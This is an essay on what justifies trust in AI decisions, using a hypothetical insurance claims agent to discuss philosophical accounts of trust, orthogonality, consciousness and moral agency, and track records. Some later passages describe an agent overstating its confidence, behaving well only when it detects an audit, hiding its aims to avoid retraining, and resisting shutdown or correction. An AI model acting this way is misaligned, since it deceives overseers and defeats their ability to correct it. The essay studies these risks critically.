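# What justifies trust in an AI's decisions: intelligence, consciousness, verification and accountability

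## What it means to trust an AI's decision

To trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a decision is, roughly, to let the decision stand while knowing that a wrong one could do harm. Banks already use such systems to score borrowers, and courts use them to assess defendants. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out when such trust makes sense, but they use the word "trust" in different ways. In everyday talk, people often consider a machine fit to decide if it reasons brilliantly or seems conscious or self-aware. Whether any of those traits makes its decisions dependable or good is a separate question, and answering it requires careful definitions.

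An insurer might hand its home and motor claims to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. The agent would read the claim form and the policy, look at photographs of the damage, write to the customer for a missing receipt, and then pay or refuse the claim. If it decided 100,000 claims a year, even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 1,000 claims wrongly paid or refused.

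Before letting the agent work alone, the insurer would want to know whether it can do the task at all. Its capability is how hard a task it can complete at least some of the time. If it has ever resolved a disputed subsidence claim correctly, it has some capability with subsidence claims. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, as distinct from its average score. An agent that approves a burst-pipe claim on Monday and refuses an identical claim on Thursday is unreliable, even if its average score for the year looks fine.

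The agent might be skilled and consistent and still aim at the wrong thing. For example, if its developers rewarded it for low payouts, it could learn to refuse the customers who seldom appeal. And when it refuses a family whose kitchen really has flooded, possibly nobody will have to explain the refusal, cover the family's loss or bear a penalty. That depends on laws, contracts and company procedure, not on the agent's skill.

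### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, as a driver does when crossing a bridge. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, which *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) calls an "extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. After somebody poisons the food in a shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there because they count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They are then relying on other people's fear and no longer trusting them. People can also feel let down by someone they trust, whereas failed reliance only disappoints them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits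 as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been keeping time for their sake. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

She also treats trust as entrusting, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care, with limited discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because nobody entrusted him with decorating. A claims agent that cancelled the policies of customers it suspected of fraud would be untrustworthy for the same reason, even if most of them had committed fraud.

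In 2014, Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment in her account of trust. She defined trusting people with a task as believing they are committed to it and relying on them to do it, a definition that *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes and criticises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on him without trusting him, since he has promised me nothing. But if we regularly eat together and he has told me what he plans to bring tomorrow, I can reasonably feel betrayed when he brings nothing.

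Hawley defines distrust as the same belief in a commitment, but without relying on the other party to meet it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* argues that doubts about the other party must also be the reason for not relying on them. A shopper may believe an online retailer's promise to deliver by Christmas but buy from the local store to support it, and she doesn't thereby distrust the retailer. Similarly, the insurer doesn't distrust the agent if it keeps human assessors on some claims to preserve their jobs or because the law demands it.

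Insurance also shows the difference between trust based on goodwill and trust based on commitment. Few policyholders think their insurer is fond of them. On Baier's account, they merely rely on it unless they credit it with at least the minimal goodwill she allows for. On Hawley's account, the signed policy is enough for trust, and for a sense of betrayal if the insurer refuses a valid claim. The agent itself has signed no such policy, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can have goodwill or commitments at all, and so whether "trust" is ever the right word for an attitude towards one.

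### Trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude that people can hold towards anyone. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a person or system, or of those behind the system, that make trust deserved. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill said in a public talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, the British Academy's summary of a session she introduced, lists honesty, competence and reliability as the things to judge.

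Trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. Prejudice about race or gender can also lead people to doubt a trustworthy speaker.

Warranted trust is trust that fits the facts, an idea engineers have long used in some form. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, argues that people's trust in an automated system should match what the system can do, so that they rely on it where it performs well and hold back where it doesn't. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the idea more exact. It holds that trust in an AI is always trust that it will uphold some "contract", meaning any definite expectation about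 its behaviour, legal or not. "Pays valid windscreen claims in full" is one contract, "does not discriminate by race" is another, and a system may keep one and break the other. The contract also includes the context, so a good record on hail damage in towns is little evidence of how a system will handle claims for flooded farms.

An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough to justify trust. Two models each get half their yes-or-no decisions right. One guesses at random, while the other has a bias that an explanation can reveal, so a user can tell in advance which kinds of case it tends to get right. Only the biased model gives the user grounds for trusting it on particular cases. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that users need access to the patterns that separate a model's correct decisions from its mistakes.

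They then define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust the model, secretly make it worse or better, and measure again. If trust doesn't change, something other than the model's trustworthiness was causing it. Their usual example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so the interface does correlate with quality, but someone who trusts the model because of its interface will go on trusting it after the model gets worse.

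The causal test is stricter than Lee and See's matching. An insurer that trusts a good claims agent because its letters are courteous has about the right amount of trust, but only by luck. If a software update makes the agent's decisions worse while its letters stay courteous, the insurer will trust it too much. A usable definition needs to exclude trust of this kind, so in this report warranted trust means trust that matches the evidence about a system, for a stated task and stakes.

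Some invented figures illustrate over-trust and under-trust. Suppose an audit finds that the agent decides 99 per cent of windscreen claims correctly, but only 85 per cent of water-damage claims. The insurer receives 60,000 windscreen claims and 20,000 water-damage claims each year. Impressed by the windscreen results, it lets the agent settle every claim alone, and about 3,000 water-damage claims go wrong. This is over-trust, which Jacovi and colleagues link to misuse. Suppose instead that a newspaper reports one of those errors, and the alarmed insurer orders staff to redo all 80,000 decisions. They find about 600 errors among the 60,000 windscreen claims, while more difficult claims wait. For windscreen claims this is under-trust, and it leads to disuse. In both cases, the insurer mistakenly applies the same level of trust to all the agent's decisions.

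How much checking each kind of claim needs depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the model's accuracy. A wrong windscreen decision costs a customer a few hundred pounds, but a wrong water-damage decision might leave them without a home. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes giving a model a separate score on each contract, which estimates how likely it is to succeed, and then weighing the scores together with the risks and consequences to decide how involved people should stay. Choosing the right level of involvement helps people use the model better, though, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, it doesn't make the model more accurate.

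### Properties that come apart

Arguments about trusting AI often confuse several properties whose definitions have little to do with one another. One is consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Being conscious doesn't guarantee good decisions. Dogs are widely thought to be conscious but can't assess an insurance claim, and a human assessor at the end of a long shift may be making mistakes without noticing.

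A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own abilities, states and situation. Calling a system "self-aware" tends to confuse this with consciousness. An office printer that tracks its ink level has a very crude self-model, but few people think it has feelings. The claims agent would have a more useful self-model if it recognized that it reads handwriting badly and passed handwritten claims to a colleague. But it could also use an excellent self-model for a bad aim, by working out which claims it could wrongly refuse without being caught.

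Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what the people affected want or ought to want. For the claims agent, those people include the insurer, honest claimants and everyone who pays premiums, and their wishes sometimes conflict. An agent might aim at fair settlements, which all of them could accept, and still read policies very badly. It needn't be conscious to have that aim, at least in the thin sense of steering towards an outcome.

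Verification means establishing by test, inspection or proof that a system has a stated property, and it covers only that property. Engineers might prove that the agent's payment software can never pay out more than the policy limit, but the proof would hold just as well for an agent that refused every claim. If an agent has a desirable property that nobody has verified, the insurer is lucky but has no way of knowing that the property is there.

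Accountability, finally, is an arrangement under which some party must explain a decision, repair the harm and bear a penalty. It can exist even when the agent is thoroughly bad, as when the insurer pays compensation and a fine every month for software it never tested. A well-aligned and carefully verified agent might have no one accountable for it if its maker has gone out of business and the insurer's terms disclaim all liability.

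All this is about what the words mean. In practice, one property might still make another more likely. For example, a good self-model might make an agent more reliable. Only evidence from real systems could show whether such links exist.

### What people go by

Psychologists have tested which of these properties lead people to accept a machine's advice. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment on American adults, run in the summer of 2024 with a preregistered analysis plan. Results from the first 200 participants were inconclusive on the main question, so the researchers recruited up to their preset maximum of 500. They analysed the 410 who remained after exclusions, which were mostly for failed attention checks.

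Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?", saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then switch. The answers shown actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice's format and accuracy. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, the extent to which ChatGPT has conscious experiences and is capable of each of 20 mental states. Ten of these related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten to experience, such as fear and pleasure.

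When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched markedly more often, while those who credited it with more experience switched slightly less. Ratings of its consciousness had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10) that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There was strong evidence against a positive link, as the data were roughly fifty times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, even though they did not switch more often.

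These findings show what people trust, but they don't establish what deserves trust. The participants who thought ChatGPT clever were deferring to the guesses of strangers, who were right about 62 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants themselves. Taking the advice did not improve their scores. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, warranted trust should rise with the accuracy of the advice, but participants who happened to receive more accurate advice did not accept more of it. However, the experiment was poorly suited to that test because it was short, the participants got no feedback on whether the advice was right, and the advice came from only ten people, so its quality may not have varied much.

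The stakes were also low, since a wrong answer about Colombia carried no penalty. Jacovi and colleagues would hesitate to call it trust when nobody risks anything. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the pattern depends on the task, and that a capacity for emotion might matter more when the advice is about a relationship or mental health.

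## The case for trusting an intelligent, conscious or self-aware machine

### Deferring to greater competence

The participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment took more advice from a machine because they thought it was intelligent, and deferring to intelligence usually serves people well. A homeowner who can't tell subsidence from ordinary settling asks a structural engineer, and if two engineers disagree, she does better to trust the more capable one. She doesn't need to follow the engineer's reasoning, and deferring is most useful when she can't. If an AI system became better than any engineer at interpreting cracks in a wall, it would be odd to prefer an engineer's opinion just because the engineer is human.

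*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration don't disturb their decisions. An insurer could make the same argument for its AI claims agent, which never gets tired and doesn't dislike rude customers.

However, besides relying on the engineer's skill, the homeowner assumes that he has roughly the motives most people have, such as wanting his fee and not wanting a house to fall on a family. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that this assumption doesn't carry over to machines. He imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people judge them on a human scale, and someone looking at their brains side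 by side might not be able to tell which was whose.

An AI can differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Evolution would probably have given an intelligent alien some interest in eating, avoiding injury and having offspring, but an AI need not have even those motives. The clever experts people have dealt with were all human, so that experience is poor evidence about a clever machine's motives.

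A defender of deference could limit it to matters of fact. The insurer might ask the agent only whether a pipe burst suddenly or had leaked for months, and leave the rest to its staff. That would be sensible, but the insurer would give up much of what it wanted, because deciding a claim also takes value judgements. Someone has to decide whether six weeks is too long to wait before reporting a leak, and how much benefit of the doubt a customer deserves if the flood destroyed her receipts. Even complete knowledge of pipes wouldn't answer these questions. To defer to the agent on them, the insurer would need some reason to think that a better reasoner also has better values.

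### From better reasoning to better values

One possible reason to trust an intelligent machine rests on the idea that there are moral truths, as there are truths of arithmetic. If so, a system that reasons better than any human should discover more of them and recognize prejudices that people have mistaken for principles. If understanding that an act is wrong also motivates a reasoner not to do it, a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave well even if nobody had programmed it to.

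The argument works only if the machine both finds out what is right and is motivated to do it, and knowing what is right doesn't guarantee that motivation. An assessor may know that refusing a claim is unfair and refuse it anyway because his bonus depends on it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, the claims agent could hold every true belief about fairness and still have no desire to be fair.

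Hume's view lends support to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system can't hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

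The thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong and some beliefs could motivate by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man will calmly choose agony on a Tuesday to avoid slight pain on a Wednesday.

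Parfit thinks such a man is irrational. Bostrom replies that he could still be excellent at prediction, planning and choosing means to his ends, which is all Bostrom means by "intelligence". Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis. The thesis looks much less startling with that word. A satnav, for example, finds the fastest route equally well whether the driver is going to a hospital or going to rob a bank.

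Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly every field) uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict that such a machine would escape human control imagine something like a cleverer person. When they add that it could have any goal, they imagine an optimiser that looks for ways to reach a goal and never examines the goal itself. Müller and Cannon accept each claim under its own sense of "intelligence", but deny that together they show that AI threatens humanity's survival.

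Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with general intelligence like a person's could reflect on its goals, as humans often do. Somebody brought up to count sand could come to wonder why he bothers, and they see no good reason why a more capable mind couldn't do the same.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites orthogonality as proof that clever machines will be dangerous, but it gives much weaker support to trust. A machine that reconsiders its goals must do so by some standard, and if its present goals supply the standard, it will mostly approve of them. Bostrom points out that an agent generally has reason to keep its final goals, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains that opponents of the orthogonality thesis need to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's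 final goals. The ability to reflect doesn't by itself provide that constraint, since people revise their goals for money or out of boredom as well as on ethical grounds.

The orthogonality thesis also proves less than some of its users suppose, because it concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the possibility of a hostile superintelligence and then overstate its probability. Bostrom distinguishes what is logically possible from what engineers could easily build, although he thinks a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. For the insurer, the thesis means only that the agent's intelligence can't show that its aims are good. The insurer therefore needs other evidence, such as how the developers trained the agent, but the thesis doesn't suggest that the agent's aims are bad.

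### A route from complex goals to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how intelligence could lead a machine to ethics after all, mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what you want. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn the details of its goal. The insurer's instruction to "settle claims fairly" is at least as vague.

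Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard. It would adjust its beliefs and half-specified goals until they fit one another, without treating any of them as beyond revision. This is Petersen's answer to a problem traced to Hume. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal, and if it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. People do seem to learn final goals, as when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer over cash, and most readers think he has improved.

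Some philosophers in the tradition of Kant think that a fully coherent agent would already be ethical. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's counterexample, a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He doesn't rely on the Kantian claim, and instead adds some facts about software. A coherent planner has to be able to count on its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street observed that Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, can't do this. He would need to hire thugs to drag him to a Tuesday operation, because when the day came he would care about the pain and try to cancel.

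A program's future selves are harder to identify than a person's. Engineers can copy, split and rewrite a program, so there is no sharp line between its later self and a descendant that continues the same project. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the program and its predecessors, including the people who designed it. To work out its own goal, the machine would therefore consider what its designers wanted, which was presumably clips that hold paper. Their goals are similarly hard to separate from other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a policy that fits everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks this search plausibly is ethical reasoning.

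The step back to the designers seems the weakest part of Petersen's argument. Evolution got people to reproduce largely by rewarding them for eating and mating, a comparison Petersen himself uses. People now understand this very well, yet many use contraception. Petersen could reply that evolution never wanted anything, so it left no goal to inherit. But children often know exactly what their parents wanted for them and choose something else.

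Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify one exact paperclip, down to the alloy and the tolerances, a machine might maximise the number of those paperclips without needing to learn anything more about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". Overall, he gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. That figure is a guess about a hypothetical machine, and few people would trust a machine with important decisions at those odds.

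Even a machine that did converge on moral truth might be unsuited to the job. The contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, is that the agent will apply the policies customers have paid for, but an agent with superb ethical insight might conclude that the money would do more good as famine relief. Müller and Cannon mention in passing that the most ethical course might be to end the human species.

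### Machines without feelings as sociopaths

Others think that a good decision-maker needs feelings as well as intelligence. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay reported by the technology site Futurism, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano warns that AI systems without consciousness will be sociopaths. He argues that humans evolved consciousness as part of a "tool kit" for empathy and social life, and that without it people would lack the means to behave well towards one another. He proposes reversing the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell a computer from a person, so that the computer has to work out whether it is talking to a human or to another computer.

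Graziano's theory of consciousness explains why he thinks engineers could supply what is missing. In the theory, as described in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of an interview with him, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and people experience that model as consciousness. Current chatbots have some pieces of this but no stable, automatic self-model. Graziano thinks a machine that can model itself and other minds could be cooperative as well as compliant, and he considers conscious AI a safer bet than "zombie AI". For example, a compliant claims agent would obey a rule against chasing bereaved customers for paperwork, while a cooperative one might notice from a letter that a customer was grieving, and wait.

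On Graziano's theory, though, the useful part is the ability to model minds. If the theory is wrong about what consciousness is, a machine could model minds expertly and feel nothing. That ability also helps a swindler as much as a friend. Semler cites research on psychopaths, who are good at working out what other people feel but don't share the feeling. Psychopaths are conscious, so they lack something more specific than consciousness.

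Graziano can accept this if he means only that consciousness is one of several tools empathy needs. In that case, making a machine conscious wouldn't by itself make it kind. According to PRISM, he also believes that current chatbots almost certainly have no genuine emotions, because they have no autonomic nervous system, which speeds the heart and causes sweating. A conscious machine without a body might lack what makes people flinch at someone else's injury.

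### Véliz's moral zombies

Graziano worries about how unconscious machines would behave. The philosopher Kenneth Himma asked whether they could be held responsible for their behaviour. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. In 2009 Himma argued that the usual conditions for moral agency presuppose consciousness. Semler gives deliberation and understanding as examples of these conditions. Nobody can fairly blame a being that neither weighs its choices nor understands that they are wrong, so on Himma's view an unconscious machine can't be accountable for its decisions.

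Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, builds a fuller argument from a famous thought experiment. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves identically, but has no experiences at all. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, insult people and apologise, without ever feeling pleasure or guilt. She thinks that algorithms resemble zombies in some respects, since they too make decisions with moral consequences and feel nothing. By sentience she means the capacity to feel, at a minimum, pleasure and pain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

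1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer to others for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, a being must value something and must understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Only a sentient being can value anything or understand what it means to inflict pain.
4. As far as anyone can tell, present algorithms are not sentient.
5. So, as far as anyone can tell, present algorithms are not moral agents.

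Véliz illustrates the second and third premises with a robot that offers to carry a stranger's shopping. She argues that the stranger's aching arms only trigger an instruction and don't give the robot a reason to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by searching the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. These algorithms never question whether this is right or quit for more respectable work.

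Véliz uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to answer the possible objection that these algorithms just aren't intelligent enough yet. More intelligence would make an algorithm better at finding vulnerable students, but it wouldn't necessarily give it the goal of leaving them alone.

Véliz doubts that machines will ever behave quite like moral agents. This is her reply to a different critic, who might say that behaving like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. She argues that programmers can only give machines stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and the machine would then not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later the machine will encounter a case that nobody thought of.

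Her larger worry is that people will blame the machine and excuse its makers. Locking up a robot would be only for show, because a robot that values nothing has nothing to lose. She concludes that responsibility belongs to the people who designed, commissioned and were supposed to supervise the algorithm.

### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued the opposite in 2004, that software can be a moral agent without having a mind, and called this "mind-less morality". As Véliz quotes them, an agent is morally accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. Responsibility also requires the right intentions. On this account, the claims agent that wrongly refuses a flooded family would be accountable for the harm, though nobody could call it wicked. An engineer could identify it as the source and switch it off without deciding whether it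 has a mind.

Véliz replies that identifying something as a moral agent already means judging it a fit target for praise or blame. Hurricanes also do harm, and nobody thinks they are agents. Much of this dispute depends on what "accountable" means. If it includes having to repair the harm, being the source of the harm is plainly not enough, since the claims agent has no money to compensate the family.

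Semler's argument is harder for Véliz to answer, because Semler keeps a demanding standard of moral agency and argues that an unconscious machine could in principle meet it. She begins with action, noting that people often act on desires that have no particular feel, as when a teacher wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard. On a popular view, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and an unconscious machine could have such states.

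On moral concepts, Semler argues that a being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, that causing it is usually wrong, and how it affects people's behavior. That seems enough for the being to know its obligations. Semler compares it to someone who has never touched sandpaper but knows that it is rough.

Responding to moral reasons might not require feeling either. Suppose a machine must choose between a short route that would injure a bystander and a longer one that would hurt nobody. It takes the longer route because of the bystander, and would have taken the short one if the path had been clear. The machine has recognised a moral consideration, given it weight and adjusted its conduct, and Semler thinks none of this requires feeling. She argues similarly about moral understanding, which she describes largely as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's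 own words why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to a new case.

Véliz thinks people need some experience of pleasure and pain to understand someone else's pain, though they need not have felt that particular pain themselves. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler doubts that experience of pleasure and pain explains this understanding. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

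The octopus example is less decisive than it looks, because everyone who reasons about octopuses has felt pain, and that may be how they know pain matters. Semler acknowledges the difficulty. Her claim that an unconscious being could have moral understanding is partly speculative, because no such being exists to test it. But she argues that defenders of a consciousness requirement must now explain what the experience of pain itself adds to knowing that pain is bad. She doesn't claim that any current AI system is a moral agent, and she expects the necessary capacities to be hard to build.

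If Véliz is right on every point, sentience is necessary for moral agency, but she says it is not sufficient. She doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents because, although they feel pleasure and pain, they lack emotions such as guilt and compassion. Semler excludes toddlers, who are also sentient, because they don't yet have moral concepts.

Moral agency does not guarantee good decisions either. An assessor who takes bribes is a moral agent, which is why people are right to blame him. If the insurer somehow discovered that its claims agent was sentient, that would remove one objection to calling it a moral agent, but the insurer would learn nothing new about how many water-damage claims it gets right.

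A system may also decide well without being a moral agent. A cash machine, for example, reliably pays out the correct sum. Véliz allows that an algorithm working from stand-ins might get things right most of the time, and her concern about unforeseen cases is about reliability. The insurer could investigate that concern by giving the agent very unusual claims, without first settling what the agent feels.

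### The case for machines that feel nothing

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, would rather trust a machine that provably has no consciousness. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain feels, and a "qualiaphobic" system is one that cannot be conscious. Hoel argues that a machine without experiences has no welfare of its own to protect, so it would have no self-centred moral reason to resist being corrected or shut down. People could also retire old models, wipe their memories and put them through harsh tests with a clear conscience.

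He contrasts this with a machine that thinks it is conscious. Such a machine might decide that it was what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a being whose happiness counts for so much that everyone else should give way to it. Some forms of utilitarianism might then require it to put machines before humans in every case. Nobody could call this a malfunction, because the machine would be following its ethics.

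Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so they can't prove that a system lacks it. Hoel therefore proposes building systems to which theories of consciousness can hardly apply. His extreme case is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made output for every input. Even if an astronomically large table gave intelligent answers, it would have almost no inner workings to which a theory could apply. Only a theory based on behaviour alone could imply that the table was conscious, and Hoel considers such theories hopeless because consciousness plainly depends on what happens in the brain. Engineers could make existing neural networks more like tables, design them so that they can't bind information into one unified experience, or remove the features that popular theories require for consciousness.

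The machine would need to believe, on good grounds, that it wasn't conscious. Hoel notes a concern that merely training a system to deny being conscious could encourage deception. He hopes that if the machine's belief were justified, it would reason that a shutdown doesn't matter and comply.

That reasoning would motivate only a machine that already cared about whose welfare counts. One that cared only about paperclips could agree that it had no feelings and keep making paperclips. The argument from intelligence has the same problem, since a machine could know what is right without being motivated to do it.

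Bostrom identifies another motive for resistance, unrelated to welfare. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep existing, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can do more to achieve the goal if it still exists. A claims agent whose goal is low payouts would have reason to avoid correction so that payouts stay low. Hoel concedes in a footnote that an unconscious machine might resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good. So his design would remove one kind of motive for resisting correction but not others. It might also make the machine less capable. Hoel cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which disabling part of its model Claude left its language ability mostly intact but weakened its multi-step reasoning. He thinks it is too early to say how much capability a machine would lose.

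Hoel also disputes the view, shared by Graziano, that conscious machines would be safer. He argues that engineers would need to know which physical states produce which feelings to give a machine something like a mother's love, and nobody knows this. Making a machine's existence more enjoyable would only give it more reason to resist being switched off. Humans are conscious, yet they don't reliably serve the interests of their genes. Semler's account gives Hoel some support, because she suggests that an unconscious agent, with no pleasures of its own to pursue, might have more desires about others than about itself.

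In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth also considers it a bad idea to create AI that is conscious or even only seems so, though he thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* (2025) describes a more modest proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Future systems might resemble oracles, which answer questions as truthfully as they can but have no goals or selves of their own. Without goals, an oracle would also lack the motive for self-preservation that Bostrom describes. The insurer could use an oracle to find out whether a pipe had burst, but a person would still have to decide what to do about each of its 100,000 claims a year.

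### Machines that know their own limits

A self-model needn't involve any feeling, so the case for trusting self-aware machines doesn't depend on which view of consciousness is right. An agent that can tell when a claim is beyond its ability can pass it to someone else. To do this well, the agent needs calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches its success rate. Of the claims it decides with 80 per cent confidence, it should get 80 per cent right.

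If an agent is calibrated, the insurer can calculate when the agent should defer to a human. Suppose a human check costs £20 and always catches a mistake. The agent should then decide alone only if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by what the mistake would cost, is less than £20. If a wrong windscreen decision costs £300, the agent needs to be about 93 per cent confident, since £20 is just under 7 per cent of £300. If a wrong water-damage decision costs £10,000, it needs to be 99.8 per cent confident. If an equally accurate agent couldn't tell its good decisions from its bad ones, the insurer would have to either check every claim of a given kind or accept the errors.

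An agent's self-knowledge can be incomplete. The agent might misread a form with no sign of an error, or meet a kind of claim so unlike its training that its confidence was no guide to its accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine how well real systems know themselves. But even an agent with a perfect self-model could use that information in more than one way.

An agent has to know which of its decisions are likely to be wrong in order to defer sensibly. Knowing what the people checking it look for, and what they will do if they find it, helps it cooperate with them. The same knowledge would also help an agent that was trying to avoid correction. If its developers rewarded it for closing claims without help, it might report 99.9 per cent confidence in every decision. If it could also recognise when someone was testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, it could defer scrupulously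 during an audit and stop when the audit ended.

It could behave like this without malice. Bostrom argues that agents have reason to prevent changes to their final goals. If an agent knew its developers would retrain it if they discovered its real aim, it would therefore have a reason to hide that aim. An agent with no self-model couldn't form such a plan, but it also couldn't tell the insurer when to call in a human.

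Bostrom describes how an agent's power over its own goals might earn it trust. Others may refuse to make a deal with an agent if they can't be sure it will keep its side. The agent might therefore rewrite itself so that honouring its commitments became a final goal, and let others verify the change. That would come close to what Hawley says trust requires, without any need for goodwill. But the verification would have to be reliable, because an agent could win the same deals by merely appearing to have changed.

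## The case for relying on track record, aims or accountable people instead

### Track record

An insurer that can't find out what its AI agent wants or feels could instead count how many claims the agent gets right. People judge most equipment this way. A nurse may not know how a digital thermometer works, but she has good reason to trust its readings if thermometers of that make have been accurate for years and somebody tests them.

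*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) builds a theory on this idea, called computational reliabilism. The theory was written for computer simulations and adapts an older philosophical view called process reliabilism. On that view, people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if they don't know how the process works.

The theory answers a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know every step that bears on whether its result is right. According to Durán and Formanek, this can happen because a computer produces and discards the steps too fast for anyone to follow, or because it keeps them all and the list is too long for anyone to check. An engineer who knows a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but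 nobody could do that for most of the programs scientists use. If believing a result required checking each step, scientists would have to give up most of what they have learned from computers.

Julian Newman argues that software is opaque only when it is badly engineered. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide low-level details so that they can think about the larger design. They therefore look to four sources of evidence outside the program: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

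For the claims agent, the theory requires much more than a high average score. Verification and validation would mean checking that the software does what its designers specified and that its decisions agree with a careful audit. Robustness analysis might test whether a decision survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a slightly darker photograph. The insurer would also study how similar systems had performed elsewhere and ask experienced loss adjusters whether the decisions made sense.

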